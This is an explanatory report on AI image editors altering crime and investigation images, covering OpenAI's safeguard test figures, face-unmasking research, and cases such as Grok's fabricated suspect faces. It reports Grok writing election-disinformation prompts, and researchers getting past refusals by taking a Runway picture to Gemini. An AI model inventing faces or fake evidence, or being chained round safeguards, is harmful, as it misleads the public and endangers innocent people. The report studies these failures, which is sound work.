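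The combined analysis matters most for investigation images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April for the previous version, did not list this analysis as a step, although the monitor it described also checked both text and images. The newer card adds "prompt intent" to what OpenAI trains the monitor to reason about. OpenAI has therefore built roughly the kind of check that Yang and colleagues recommend, and an image editor could use it to refuse to alter investigation images.

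OpenAI's safeguards currently check for malice, so a well-meant request to make a petrol station robber's face clearer would probably pass. All four layers apply the same OpenAI policy, so if that policy doesn't treat inventing a suspect's face as a violation, all four will miss it. A request to put a gun in the robber's hand is more likely to be blocked because it looks more like an attempt to deceive.

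OpenAI's card does warn that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of people and sensitive events, and a doctored crime photo fits that description. OpenAI also reports that Images 2.5 keeps more of the original detail when it edits. This should reduce stray changes like the extra watch in the Kirk photo, but it probably also makes an invented face harder to spot, because everything around the face still looks like the picture the police released.

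### What OpenAI's test figures measure

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce images that violate its policies. Users would have seen a violating image in 1.09% of cases with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% with Images 2.0. Neither improvement on Images 2.0 is statistically significant. Most of the attacks failed because the model drew something harmless, as Sunburst did for 77.0% of the prompts. Moderation blocked another 21.9% with Sunburst.

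The card breaks these results down by subject: sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse, wrongdoing, and a mixed "other" category. It has no category for evidence. The closest is probably "other", which includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. In that category, violating images got past the safeguards in 1.64% of Sunburst cases and 1.53% of Flare cases. Wrongdoing had the highest rates for both models, at 2.86% and 3.27%, but these rates reflect very few images. The percentages are consistent with a set of 245 prompts in which seven images got past the safeguards with Sunburst, eight with Flare and six with Images 2.0.

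These figures are of little use for estimating how often ChatGPT falsifies investigation images. The test counts violations of OpenAI's own policy, so an invented portrait of a masked suspect could well count as a safe result. The card also gives no separate score for the combined analysis of image and instruction, or for edits rather than pictures made from text alone. Because all the prompts were attacks, the test can't measure how often the safeguards block legitimate users.

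The card for Images 2.0 reports larger percentages for a different measure, the share of policy-violating images that OpenAI's safeguards caught. OpenAI generated the images from adversarial prompts and had a grader decide which ones violated policy. It tested both the instant mode and the thinking mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before generating an image.

| Images 2.0 test | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
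|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to violate policy | 685 | 464 |
| Violating images caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violating images missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Comparing the April and September figures doesn't show whether fewer bad images now get through. In April the safeguards caught 96.1% of the 685 violating images and missed 3.9%, while September's 1.09% is a share of all the prompts. The last row of the table puts the April results on roughly the September basis, but they still aren't comparable, because the rate for Images 2.0 is 0.87% or 0.84% in its own card and 1.64% in the later one. The model didn't get worse in between, so the two tests must have differed, for example in their prompts or in how the pictures were graded. The only fair comparison between the versions is the one inside the September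 card, where all three models were given the same test.

By the April card's figures, users would have seen a violating image about equally often in thinking and instant modes. The safeguards caught a smaller share of violating images in thinking mode (87.5%, against 96.1% in instant mode), but that model also produced fewer of them. Only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, against 22.0% in instant mode, which OpenAI attributes to training the model to turn a harmful request into a safe one.

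The April card also shows how OpenAI adds a new category. A bioweapons expert found that some of the model's diagrams were accurate enough to help a novice with dangerous tasks. OpenAI then wrote a biological risk policy for images, tested how well the monitor applied it on 772 images, and ran the monitor on every upload and output. A category for investigation images could follow the same steps. OpenAI would need to define which edits count, collect police stills, doorbell frames and similar-looking harmless pictures, and publish how often the monitor was right. This could be harder than it was for biology, because a diagram of a toxin is dangerous whoever draws it, while a dim picture of a man in a shop may or may not come from a criminal inquiry.

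### Grok and the redacted Epstein photos

The closest thing to a real-world test of an AI editor on investigation images took place on X. In early 2026 the US Department of Justice released 3.5 million pages of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, including photos with black boxes over the faces of women and children. Some X users asked Grok to remove the boxes, and one such post had more than 17.6 million views, according to the German broadcaster DW.

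Bellingcat published its findings on 10 February, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1511* (2026). The group found 31 requests users made between 30 January and 5 February, and Grok had produced images in response to 27 of them. Bellingcat described some of the images as believable and others as "comically bad", according to Landymore's *Creeps Are Using Grok to Unblur Children’s Faces in the Epstein Files*. Some of Grok's refusals cited the victims' anonymity, and another claimed that it could not edit images at all.

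Bellingcat then contacted X and got no reply, but Grok's behaviour changed. Grok ignored 14 of the 16 requests the group found after that, and answered others with completely different pictures. When a user complained, Grok replied that the law and ethics protected the identities of minors in the files.

Bellingcat counted a small number of requests from real users and did not run a controlled test with the same pictures and wording before and after. Still, Grok went from answering 27 of 31 requests to ignoring 14 of 16, a change too large to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that someone at the company intervened. If so, Grok had been answering these requests because nobody had decided to stop it, and the company could block most of them quickly once it chose to.

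Grok's refusal to uncover faces in the Epstein photos does not show that it could as easily refuse to unmask any suspect. Those photos came from a famous case, and solid black boxes over faces are easy to recognise. A doorbell still of a man with a scarf over his mouth offers far fewer clues. Grok's stated reason, protecting victims whose identities the government has hidden, would not apply to a masked robber or to the ICE agent whose false face Grok had supplied a few weeks earlier.

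A company can also restrict one of its products but not another. In January, after users had got Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, X announced new restrictions. The separate Grok app and website still made such pictures after X's update, according to a timeline by Futurism. Bellingcat's count covered requests on X, so it doesn't show whether the app and website also stopped uncovering faces in the Epstein photos.

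### Fake evidence of election fraud

Fake pictures of ballot fraud are a useful comparison because, like doctored crime photos, they appear to show that someone broke the law. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools on such pictures between February and August 2026. Its vice president Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the report on the tests, described the method to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

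The researchers first posed as people who believed in election conspiracies and put false claims to six chatbots. All six disputed every claim, even under pressure, although half of their answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. The researchers then asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for images and other media that would support the same claims. Most refused, but Grok wrote them. The researchers gave the prompts to a range of AI tools and asked chatbots whether the resulting fakes were authentic. Most of the chatbots got this wrong, even for images they had made themselves.

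Every tool produced some convincing fakes. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, lists a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a government memo about huge numbers of ineligible voters, and an invented raid on people registering voters. Norden said each tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, which can't be compared with OpenAI's rate of 1.09%. He also noticed that the tools often added unrequested details, such as government seals and real officials, which made the fakes more persuasive.

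In October the Brennan Center reran its image prompts on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company had made real improvements. According to Ahmed, ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the first round but now consistently answered with cartoons. Ahmed also reports that Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and that Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the words.

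OpenAI's usage policies forbid election interference, and its image tests include a political category. Naming the category did not prevent every fake, but it gave OpenAI a rule to enforce, and enforcement had improved by October. By contrast, Grok told the researchers that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities, then wrote the prompts. A chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence, but Norden said that Grok's published instructions included such a list and that it omitted election disinformation. In later runs Grok no longer mentioned the list but still wrote all the prompts. If an AI model allows whatever its rules leave out, the lack of an evidence category matters in practice.

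As early as March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), which campaigns against online disinformation, got misleading voting images in 59% of its test runs on four generators. The rate was 65% for Midjourney and 55% for ChatGPT Plus. Providers therefore had more than two years' warning about fake evidence on voting, a subject that gets far more attention than CCTV stills. The Brennan Center used different prompts, so the two studies do not show a trend.

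Some of the companies' rules cover where pictures appear. For the 2026 midterms, Google pointed to its search and advertising policies on deception and manipulated media, and to YouTube, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. These rules can limit the spread of a fake on Google's own services, but they don't determine which pictures Gemini will make or affect a fake that somebody posts to a neighbourhood group.

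OpenAI's cartoons are a promising alternative to refusal, but they would suit some investigation images better than others. Nobody will mistake a cartoon robber with a gun for CCTV footage. A cartoon that removes a suspect's mask is riskier, because people are used to identifying suspects from police sketches. They might compare the drawing with their neighbours even though the model made up the nose and jaw.

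The Brennan researchers also found weaknesses that would affect any rule on investigation images. In the first round, the slower version of ChatGPT refused to make a fake Department of Homeland Security memo, offered a copy with a watermark labeling it fictional, and would not remove the watermark. The faster version removed it when the researchers asked. OpenAI had closed this gap by October, when the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused outright.

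Nobody has closed the equivalent gap between companies. When the researchers asked Runway, another AI image tool, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it made the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary post. They uploaded that picture to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, and it did. The instruction and the uploaded picture each seem harmless on their own, but the edit created false evidence of a crime. A safeguard could have detected this only by assessing what the finished picture would appear to prove.

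## Can AI recover a hidden or blurred face?

AI can recover some information about who is in a poor-quality image, but not enough to identify a stranger reliably. How much it can recover depends on what the camera recorded. A blurred face still contains a little information about every feature, but when a mask covers the mouth and chin, AI can only infer them from the eyes and forehead.

### Why many faces fit one image

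Take a sharp grey portrait of 128 by 128 pixels, which contains 16,384 brightness values. Now suppose the person stood too far from the camera, so that it recorded the face at only 16 by 16 pixels. In a simple model of the camera, each of the 256 recorded pixels is the average of a block of 8 by 8 pixels in the sharp portrait. That gives one equation per block:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆₄) / 64 = y

The editor has y and needs to recover the 64 values of x. If y is 120, every pixel in the block could be 120, or half could be 100 and half 140, forming a wrinkle, the edge of a nostril or meaningless speckle. Over the whole face there are 256 equations for 16,384 unknowns, so a vast number of portraits shrink to the same small image. The problem is *underdetermined*, meaning it has too few equations to give a single answer.

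A generative model settles on one of these portraits by drawing on its training pictures. Bayes' rule describes the choice:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

Here p(y | x) is how well a sharp portrait x fits the recorded image y, and p(x) is how likely such a face is, based on the training data. Every portrait whose block averages match the small image fits it equally well, so the choice among them depends entirely on p(x), which contains no information about this particular suspect.

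Recovering a face is less difficult than the count of unknowns suggests, because neighbouring pixels in a face are usually alike and most faces share a layout. The 256 averages may be enough to show that a man has a dark beard, which rules out many people. But each block covers roughly a centimetre of a real face, and the averages can't show any detail smaller than that, such as a mole or the corner of an eye.

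Developers of restoration software run into the same limit. *HDRFace* (2026), which describes a recent method, reports in its failure analysis that when the input had lost the cues to identity, the correct face stayed ambiguous even for a strong generative model. In one case the method largely preserved the person's identity and expression but could still invent or over-sharpen the fringe, eye corners, teeth and earrings.

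Real CCTV is harder to restore than the example because the editor doesn't know how the lens, noise and compression damaged the picture. Engineers call restoration without that knowledge *blind* face restoration. *Bridging Information Asymmetry* (2026) warns that random variation in the output makes such restoration less reliable where identity matters, and proposes a more deterministic method. That would help an examiner repeat the result, but the repeated result could still be the wrong face.

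Number plates show the problem clearly, because a digit is either right or wrong. *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (2026) compared a generative restorer with non-generative ones on plates seen at steep angles. When the image held little information, the generative model drew clean, plausible digits, and in one case turned the leading 1 of 132086 into a 9. A non-generative model left a blur, which a confidence check could reject. A viewer is even less likely to notice an error in a restored face, because a face has no digits to look up.

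A mask hides more than blurring does. The photo doesn't record the covered part of the face, even as averages, so AI can only guess the mouth from statistics. The visible half suggests an age, a sex and an ancestry, which make some jaws more likely than others, and a tight mask may also show the outline of the chin. Many different mouths would still fit the same photo.

An edited image can't contain more information about a person than the uploaded image did. This follows from the data-processing inequality, I(P; X) ≤ I(P; Y), where P is the person, Y is the uploaded image, X is the edited one, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality applies because the editor computes X from Y plus random noise, and neither the computation nor the noise uses any other information about the person. An edit can still make the information in Y easier for a viewer or a program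 to use, which explains some of the successes described below.

An editor can recover more of a face than the image shows only if it has other pictures of the same person. *IConFace* (Niu, Zhang and Qing, 2026) describes a system that uses up to three such pictures to restore lasting details that the damaged image has lost. This could work well for a family repairing an old photo of a grandparent. In an investigation, though, someone has to decide who the suspect is before choosing the reference photos, and the restored face will then tend to look like that person.

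### How Cooper and Farid tested unmasking

Cooper and Farid measured how closely faces unmasked by commercial editors resemble the real ones. They used three sets of photos:

- *Different-ID* has one photo each of 400 people, half of them women, with 100 people in each of four racial groups.
- *Same-ID* has two photos each of 100 people, taken in different places, lighting and poses.
- *US-Senators* has two photos each of 91 senators who served between 2019 and 2021. One is a news photo in which the senator wears a mask, and the other is the official portrait.

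In the first test, Cooper and Farid cut the 400 faces at the bridge of the nose and asked the AI editors ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to reconstruct each whole face. They gave Grok only 80 of these because it had no automated interface for image editing. In the second test, they asked ChatGPT and Gemini to reconstruct the features beneath the senators' masks.

To score the results they used ArcFace, a widely used face recognition system. It converts a face into a list of 512 numbers, and the similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

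similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have nothing in common. The lowest possible score is −1. The table gives the average scores and their standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores vary.

| Comparison | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two real photos of the same person | 0.71 | 0.08 |
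| Real photos of two different people, same gender and race | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Half-face completed by ChatGPT, against the original | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Half-face completed by Gemini, against the original | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Half-face completed by Grok, against the original | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Senator unmasked by ChatGPT, against the portrait | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Senator unmasked by Gemini, against the portrait | 0.37 | 0.09 |

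All of the reconstructions resemble the right person much more than a random stranger would, but much less than a second photo of that person does. For the half-faces, Cooper and Farid express the shortfall from a second photo as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation. Researchers often call 0.8 a large effect. Here d was 4.1 for ChatGPT, 2.3 for Grok and 2.1 for Gemini. A newer recognition system, AdaFace, gave similar values.

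The half-face test was easier than real unmasking in one way, because it compared the editor's result with the photo it came from, which had the same pose and lighting. This probably raised the scores. The test was also harder in one way, because the cut removed every trace of the lower face. The senators' photos avoid both problems, so they are the better guide to what happens when someone unmasks a suspect.

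The result also depends on luck. ChatGPT's 100 versions of one senator scored between 0.29 and 0.54 and averaged 0.42. Gemini's ranged from 0.21 to 0.36 and averaged 0.28.

### What the error rates mean for a search

Cooper and Farid set five match thresholds, each for a different false match rate, and counted a miss whenever a senator's unmasked picture scored below the threshold against the senator's own portrait. The table gives their results for the ChatGPT and Gemini pictures combined. The second column is the false match rate multiplied by one million, which is the number of strangers who would match in a database of that size.

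| False match rate | Wrong candidates per million | Misses between two real photos (ArcFace) | Misses after AI unmasking (ArcFace) | Misses after AI unmasking (AdaFace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.0000% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.0000% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.0001% | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.0006% | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 0.0049% | 52.3% | 44.5% |

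Suppose the police run an unmasked face through a database of a million people at the 0.01% setting. The search returns about 100 wrong names, and it misses the right one in 28.6% of cases. Someone who picked a name from the list at random would be right less than 1% of the time. Ranking the list by score would improve the odds, but the list would still include about 100 innocent people.

At the strictest setting, a search returns only one wrong name on average but misses the right name in 52.3% of cases, so about two in three of the names it returns are wrong. These figures assume that the culprit is in the database, and if he isn't, every name returned is wrong.

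Running the edit again doesn't help, because a user who doesn't know the true face can't tell which version is closest to it, and each new version adds its own wrong candidates. Judging by the scores for different people, the strictest threshold is roughly 0.4. At that threshold, only some of ChatGPT's 100 versions of the senator would match the portrait, and none of Gemini's would.

The numbers in the table are less exact than they look. The 400 faces, split evenly by gender and race, give about 9,800 pairs of different people within those groups, far too few to observe a one-in-a-million event. Cooper and Farid fitted a bell curve to the scores and read the thresholds from its tail. If real scores have a fatter tail than the curve, more strangers will match. The miss rates for real photos must also come from a curve, since 100 pairs can't produce a rate of 0.0049%.

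The false match rates may also be inaccurate for invented faces. Cooper and Farid calibrated them on pairs of real photos and did not report how often an unmasked senator matches somebody else. An editor that tends to generate typical faces might produce more false matches than real photos do. But Cooper and Farid compared people of the same gender and race, who are the hardest to tell apart. The software could more easily reject many of the people in a mixed database, so the true number of wrong candidates could be below 100.

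None of this measures how people respond to a picture of an unmasked suspect on social media. They compare it with people they know or have seen in the news, without applying a threshold. That is how the false face of the ICE agent in Minneapolis led people to wrongly identify him as Steve Grove.

### How much comes from the uncovered face

One result in the same table favours unmasking. At a false match rate of 1%, 91.9% of the unmasked senators still matched their portraits. That false match rate would be too high for searching a million faces, but unmasking could help with a short list. Among ten suspects, detectives would expect only about 0.1 false matches.

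However, the software might have matched most of those senators from the eyes and forehead alone. Cooper and Farid do not report how well the original masked photos matched the portraits, so it is unclear whether the editor's invented mouth improved the matches, worsened them or made no difference.

Other studies have tested face recognition on masked photos without editing them. *MFR 2021* (Boutros, Damer and colleagues, 2021) used webcam videos of 47 people in real masks. Standard ArcFace missed 6.0% of matches at a false match rate of 1%, and 7.2% at 0.1%. For Cooper and Farid's digitally unmasked senators, the figures were 8.1% and 17.3%, so recognition worked better on the unedited photos, especially at the 0.1% rate.

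A much larger test supports this. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 152 algorithms for the US standards agency NIST, using 6.2 million travel and immigration photos and adding masks digitally. At a false match rate of 0.001%, the best algorithms missed about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which covered around 70% of the face. Many other algorithms performed badly, and some that were good with bare faces missed between 10% and 40% of masked ones. The unmasked senators had a miss rate of 40.7% at the same false match rate.

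These comparisons are not quite fair to the editors, because the people in both studies were mostly looking at the camera, while news photographers caught the senators in varied poses and light. Boutros and colleagues also left out about 4% of the pairs because the software couldn't find a face. Still, the gap is large, so investigators with a masked photo and a database should probably try a recognition system built for masks before using an editor to invent the covered part of the face.

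Cooper and Farid mention such systems but set them aside because the systems match masked faces against known reference databases, whereas in their scenario the subject's identity is entirely unknown. This distinction is weak for a police search. Police would also have to run an unmasked face through a database to get a name, and they could run the masked original through the same one. The distinction makes more sense for members of the public, who may have only a general search engine or their own memory.

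Several studies compared the same photos before and after filling in the hidden part, and some found an improvement. *Face Mask Removal with Region-attentive Face Inpainting* (Yang, 2024) added digital masks to photos of celebrities and trained a model to remove them. The face recognition model ArcFace was 70.0% accurate on the masked faces, 73.9% after Yang's model filled them in, and 76.4% on the true faces. Four other methods reached between 72.1% and 73.7%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the uncovered part of the face, and the best reconstruction recovered about three-fifths of the accuracy lost to the mask.

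In *Does Generative Face Completion Help Face Recognition?*, Mathai, Masi and AbdAlmageed (2019) placed realistic digital objects over faces and had a model fill in the covered areas. They then tested how accurately two recognition systems could tell whether a pair of photos showed the same person. Filling in the area behind a hand raised accuracy from 96.1% to 97.2% on one system and from 93.1% to 95.5% on the other. Filling in the area under a cap lowered accuracy on the first system, from 95.3% to 93.6%, and raised it slightly on the second.

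The benefit was larger in a harder test with sunglasses, where the system had to pick the right person from a watch list or recognise that he wasn't on it. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it succeeded for 82.7% of bare faces and 41.8% of faces in sunglasses. When the model replaced the sunglasses with invented eyes, the system succeeded for 56.5%.

This is consistent with the ceiling from information theory. Mathai and colleagues deliberately used recognition systems that nobody had adapted to covered faces. Such systems treat sunglasses as part of the face, which causes errors. Replacing the sunglasses with invented eyes reduces those errors and lets the systems make better use of the nose and mouth, which the camera did record. A system that ignored the covered region might improve as much without invented eyes.

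Results from other specialised models vary. Randhawa, Patel and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning Representations for Masked Facial Recovery* that their unmasking method improves verification, the task of deciding whether two photos show the same person. *Contrastive Attention Network with Dense Field Estimation for Face Completion* (2021) reports a large improvement for its own method, but finds that some competing methods made verification less accurate than leaving the mask on. On one set of photos, a competing method's gain was only 0.006%.

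Yang's program keeps the visible pixels of the original and adds new ones only where the mask was. Commercial editors also redraw the eyes, so they may damage the part of the face that was real. This may be one reason the unmasked senators did so poorly compared with the unedited faces in the other studies.

Cooper and Farid acknowledge that editors may reconstruct public figures better if their photos appear often in the training data. If a senator's eyes are visible, an editor trained on many photos of that senator can reproduce the mouth from what it learned, which it can't do for an unknown robber. ChatGPT's results loosely fit this explanation. It did better on the senators than on the half-faces, and its scores for the senators varied much more than Gemini's, as one would expect if its training data included many photos of some senators and very few of others. But the masks also differed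 in how much they covered, so this is only weak evidence.

Cooper and Farid used gpt-image-1.5 and gemini-2.5-flash-image, and OpenAI has since released Images 2.0 and 2.5. But newer models still can't work out a hidden mouth from the eyes, because people with similar eyes have different mouths. A fair new test would use private individuals, score each masked photo before and after the edit, and compare the edited faces with those of strangers.

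The missing comparison matters less for a refusal policy than for science. If most of the correct matches come from the uncovered part of the face, an investigator loses little when an editor refuses to fill in the rest. Even if the invented mouth improves matching, the miss rates are far too high for anyone to treat the result as a portrait of the suspect.

### Blurred faces and extra video frames

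*Peepers & Pixels* (2025) quotes forensic guidance that facial recognition software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes. In the fictional petrol station still, the robber's face is about 40 pixels wide, so his eyes are probably fewer than 20 pixels apart. *Peepers & Pixels* adds that researchers have done relatively little systematic work on how low resolution affects people's ability to recognise faces.

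The best evidence that AI can help with such faces comes from methods that use several frames of video. If a man walks past a camera, each frame records slightly different averages of his face, because the pixels fall in different places. In the earlier example, nine frames of 16 by 16 pixels would give up to 2,304 equations instead of 256. That is still far fewer than the 16,384 unknowns, but each equation comes from a measurement of the man's own face. Extra frames also reduce noise: if the errors are independent, averaging N frames divides the typical error by √N, so nine frames cut it to a third.

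dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models*, built a system called FASR++ on this idea. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies one small reference image and several other poor images of the same person.
2. AdaFace turns each of the other images into a list of 512 numbers that describes the face.
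3. A small network merges the lists. It takes their average and adds a correction that it has learned from pairs of sharp and degraded photos.
4. A diffusion model draws a sharp face, guided by both the reference image and the merged list.
5. The system does this twice and averages the two faces, to reduce random variation.

With simple averaging, the merged lists had an average similarity of 0.162 to a sharp photo of the same person. The correction raised this to 0.350.

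dos Santos and colleagues tested the system on 500 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, and on 90 people from Quis-Campi, a set of surveillance images. They shrank the test images by a factor of eight in each direction, as in the worked example, and enlarged them again by bicubic interpolation. AdaFace then compared each restored face with one clear photo of every person in the test. The table shows how often the right person came first.

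| Image given to AdaFace | Celebrity photos (500 people) | Surveillance images (90 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resolution image, no AI | 11.8% | 31.1% |
| GFPGAN, from one image | 19.8% | 17.8% |
| SDE-SR, from one image | 45.6% | 47.1% |
| FASR++, from several images | 59.6% | 52.2% |

A random guess would be right 0.2% of the time for the celebrities and 1.1% for the surveillance set, so even the blurred images held some information about identity. FASR++ used that information much better. It helped most with the celebrities, for whom it had more than eight extra images per person, compared with five for the surveillance set.

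The result for SDE-SR, an earlier diffusion model, does more to weaken the case for editors refusing to sharpen faces. Using only one image, SDE-SR quadrupled the success rate on the celebrity photos and raised it by half on the surveillance images. Generative sharpening of a single still can therefore help a recognition system. As with the sunglasses, the likely reason is that AdaFace works better on a sharp face than a blurred one, even when both contain the same information.

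But a user can't count on this improvement. On the surveillance images, GFPGAN, a face restoration model from 2021, cut the identification success rate from 31.1% to 17.8%, even though its pictures were closer to the true photos than the blurred ones were by a standard measure of visual similarity. A user can't tell from sharpness alone whether a restoration has helped identification, as SDE-SR's did, or hurt it, as GFPGAN's did. NIST (2026) warns that generative tools for increasing resolution create visually appealing pictures, and notes that under forensic standards examiners base their final opinion on the original.

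The test was also easier than a real case. Every image had lost detail in the same known way, whereas a screenshot from a doorbell camera has blur and compression that the developers can't predict. The software chose among 90 or 500 people, all of them in the database, rather than a million. The test used AdaFace both to guide FASR++ and to score its results, which probably inflated its scores compared with methods that didn't use AdaFace. Even so, FASR++ failed to put the right celebrity first in about 40% of cases. In its worst failures, it removed a pair of glasses, or smeared glasses and reflected sunlight across the skin around the eyes. Dos Santos and colleagues say FASR++ may be more sensitive than other methods to changes in pose and lighting.

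FASR++ differs from an ordinary edit request mainly in what the user supplies. Someone who uploads one screenshot to ChatGPT and asks for a clearer face gives it only one view of the suspect. The police or the camera's owner may have the whole video and can use the other frames, as long as they are sure that every frame shows the same person. If two men in similar jackets walk past, the system could merge their faces into one that belongs to neither man.

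FASR++ is still generative, and its final picture contains details that no frame recorded. An investigator could avoid inventing a face by comparing the merged list of numbers directly with the database. Plain averaging of aligned frames would also avoid this, and would count as conventional enhancement.

Extra frames help much less when a suspect wears a mask, because the mask covers the same part of his face in every frame unless it slips. If it does slip, a frame that shows his mouth is better evidence than any reconstruction.

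## What altered images have done to investigations

Altered crime pictures have contributed to the harassment of an innocent man, fed claims that police were holding the wrong suspect, and embarrassed several police forces. They could also waste detectives' time, mislead witnesses and prejudice juries, but the evidence for those harms is much weaker.

### The Charlie Kirk shooting

A gunman shot Kirk at an event at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. The next day the FBI released stills from a stairwell camera and asked the public to help identify a "person of interest". According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), only one of the six stills shows the face from the front, and a cap and sunglasses cover much of it.

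X users asked Grok to enhance the pictures that same day. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that Grok drew a different person, turned the flag on the man's shirt into a white patch with random shapes, and changed the outline of his sunglasses. In response to one request for better quality, Grok made him look like the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. CBS News found an AI-generated video of the suspect with smoothed features and a jumbled shirt design. An X user with more than 2 million followers had posted it, and others had reposted it thousands of times.

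The Washington County Sheriff's Office shared one of Grok's pictures on 11 September, calling it "much clearer" than those in the media. The picture had Grok's watermark. Comparing it with the FBI's still would also have shown that it had been altered. DW found a gibberish symbol on the cap and a person in black trousers who is not in the original. The office later added a disclaimer.

On 12 September the authorities released a mugshot of Tyler Robinson, the 22-year-old they accuse of killing Kirk. TikTok and X users compared it with the altered face, pointed to differences in the nose, chin and lips, and concluded that the man in custody was not the man on the stairs. Gizmodo's *World’s Dumbest People Think They Can Solve the Nancy Guthrie Ransom Case* (2026) reports that people made such comparisons using images shared by the activist Laura Loomer.

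The altered pictures had been online for only about a day when police arrested Robinson, and there is no report that they led detectives to pursue anyone else. The documented harm came after the arrest. People had made the pictures to help find the suspect, and others then used them to argue that he was innocent. The features these users listed came from Grok, though someone determined to doubt the arrest could have found differences in the grainy original too.

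### Steve Grove and the unmasked agent

An ICE agent shot Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026. A bystander's video shows the agent with his face covered, and X users uploaded frames from it and asked Grok to remove the mask. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several of the resulting images. In one, the man points while holding a phone, and in another he smiles. A Facebook post with one of these pictures asked readers to identify him and call the Minneapolis police immediately.

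By that evening the picture was circulating with the name Steve Grove. Nobody has established where the name came from. A man called Steven Grove owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and Tuquero notes that he resembles the face Grok made, so somebody may have matched the two by eye or with a face search engine. The name could also have started as a separate rumour that the picture then made more believable. Grove pointed out that he never goes by "Steve", doesn't live in Minnesota and has 20 inches of hair, according to MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*.

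The harm to Grove is much clearer than how his name came up. He woke on 8 January to find his personal and business Facebook pages full of accusations. Misbar (2026), a fact-checking site, reports threats against him and his family and damage to his business's reputation. Meta then removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal, which left him with one fewer way to tell people they had the wrong man.

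The other target, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, seems to have shared only a name with the agent, and strangers had given the agent that name by mistake. His newspaper suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign. An invented face may have led people to one innocent man, whose name then led them to the publisher, whether or not he looked like the picture.

Several news organisations, including the Star Tribune, identified the agent as Jonathan Ross without any help from the unmasked picture. Court documents show that a car had dragged Ross during a traffic stop the previous June, which matched details that Vice President JD Vance gave about the agent.

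### Nancy Guthrie's doorbell camera

Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the television host Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona, in early February 2026. On 10 February the FBI released doorbell camera video and stills of a masked person at her door.

That day Matt Wallace, whom Gizmodo calls a popular distributor of misinformation, asked Grok to remove "the kidnapper's mask". He posted the resulting face with the comment "Better than nothing". Other users asked for colourised versions and close-ups, and one had Grok put a keffiyeh, a scarf associated with Palestinians, on the suspect's head. Adding the scarf could not have helped anyone find Guthrie, but it could have directed suspicion at an ethnic group.

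Reports of the case don't name anyone whom strangers accused because of these pictures, but one altered picture did prompt an official warning. According to The Daily Beast, someone drove a truck around Tucson with an AI-altered image of a woman in a face mask and a request for help with the case. Sheriff Chris Nanos said this led his department to issue an advisory. The department was worried about fraud rather than a false identification, so it told people not to send money or scan QR codes.

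The Guthrie case may be more typical than the Good case. Many people generate false faces, others laugh at them or share them, and no real person is lastingly identified as the one pictured. The harm depends partly on chance, such as whether a face looks like somebody a user can find.

### Edits that changed the event

Two other Minnesota cases from January 2026 involved pictures of people whose identities were known. In the first, somebody used AI to enhance a grainy frame from a video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis. Full Fact found that in the enhanced image an agent's head and hands had disappeared and a leg had merged with a gun on the ground.

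Some viewers thought the enhanced frame showed a gun in Pretti's hand before the agents shot him, according to Lead Stories (2026). Briceño (2026) examined the same false claim for PolitiFact in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*. The sharpened image misled viewers about whether Pretti was holding a weapon, which can decide how people judge the officers who killed him.

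Senator Dick Durbin displayed what was apparently the same AI-enhanced frame, with its headless agent, on the floor of the US Senate. The Peninsula carried the news agency AFP's account of his speech, in which he condemned the killing. So he relied on a faulty picture that others had taken as evidence against Pretti. A policy that refused only to unmask or sharpen faces would not have prevented either mistake.

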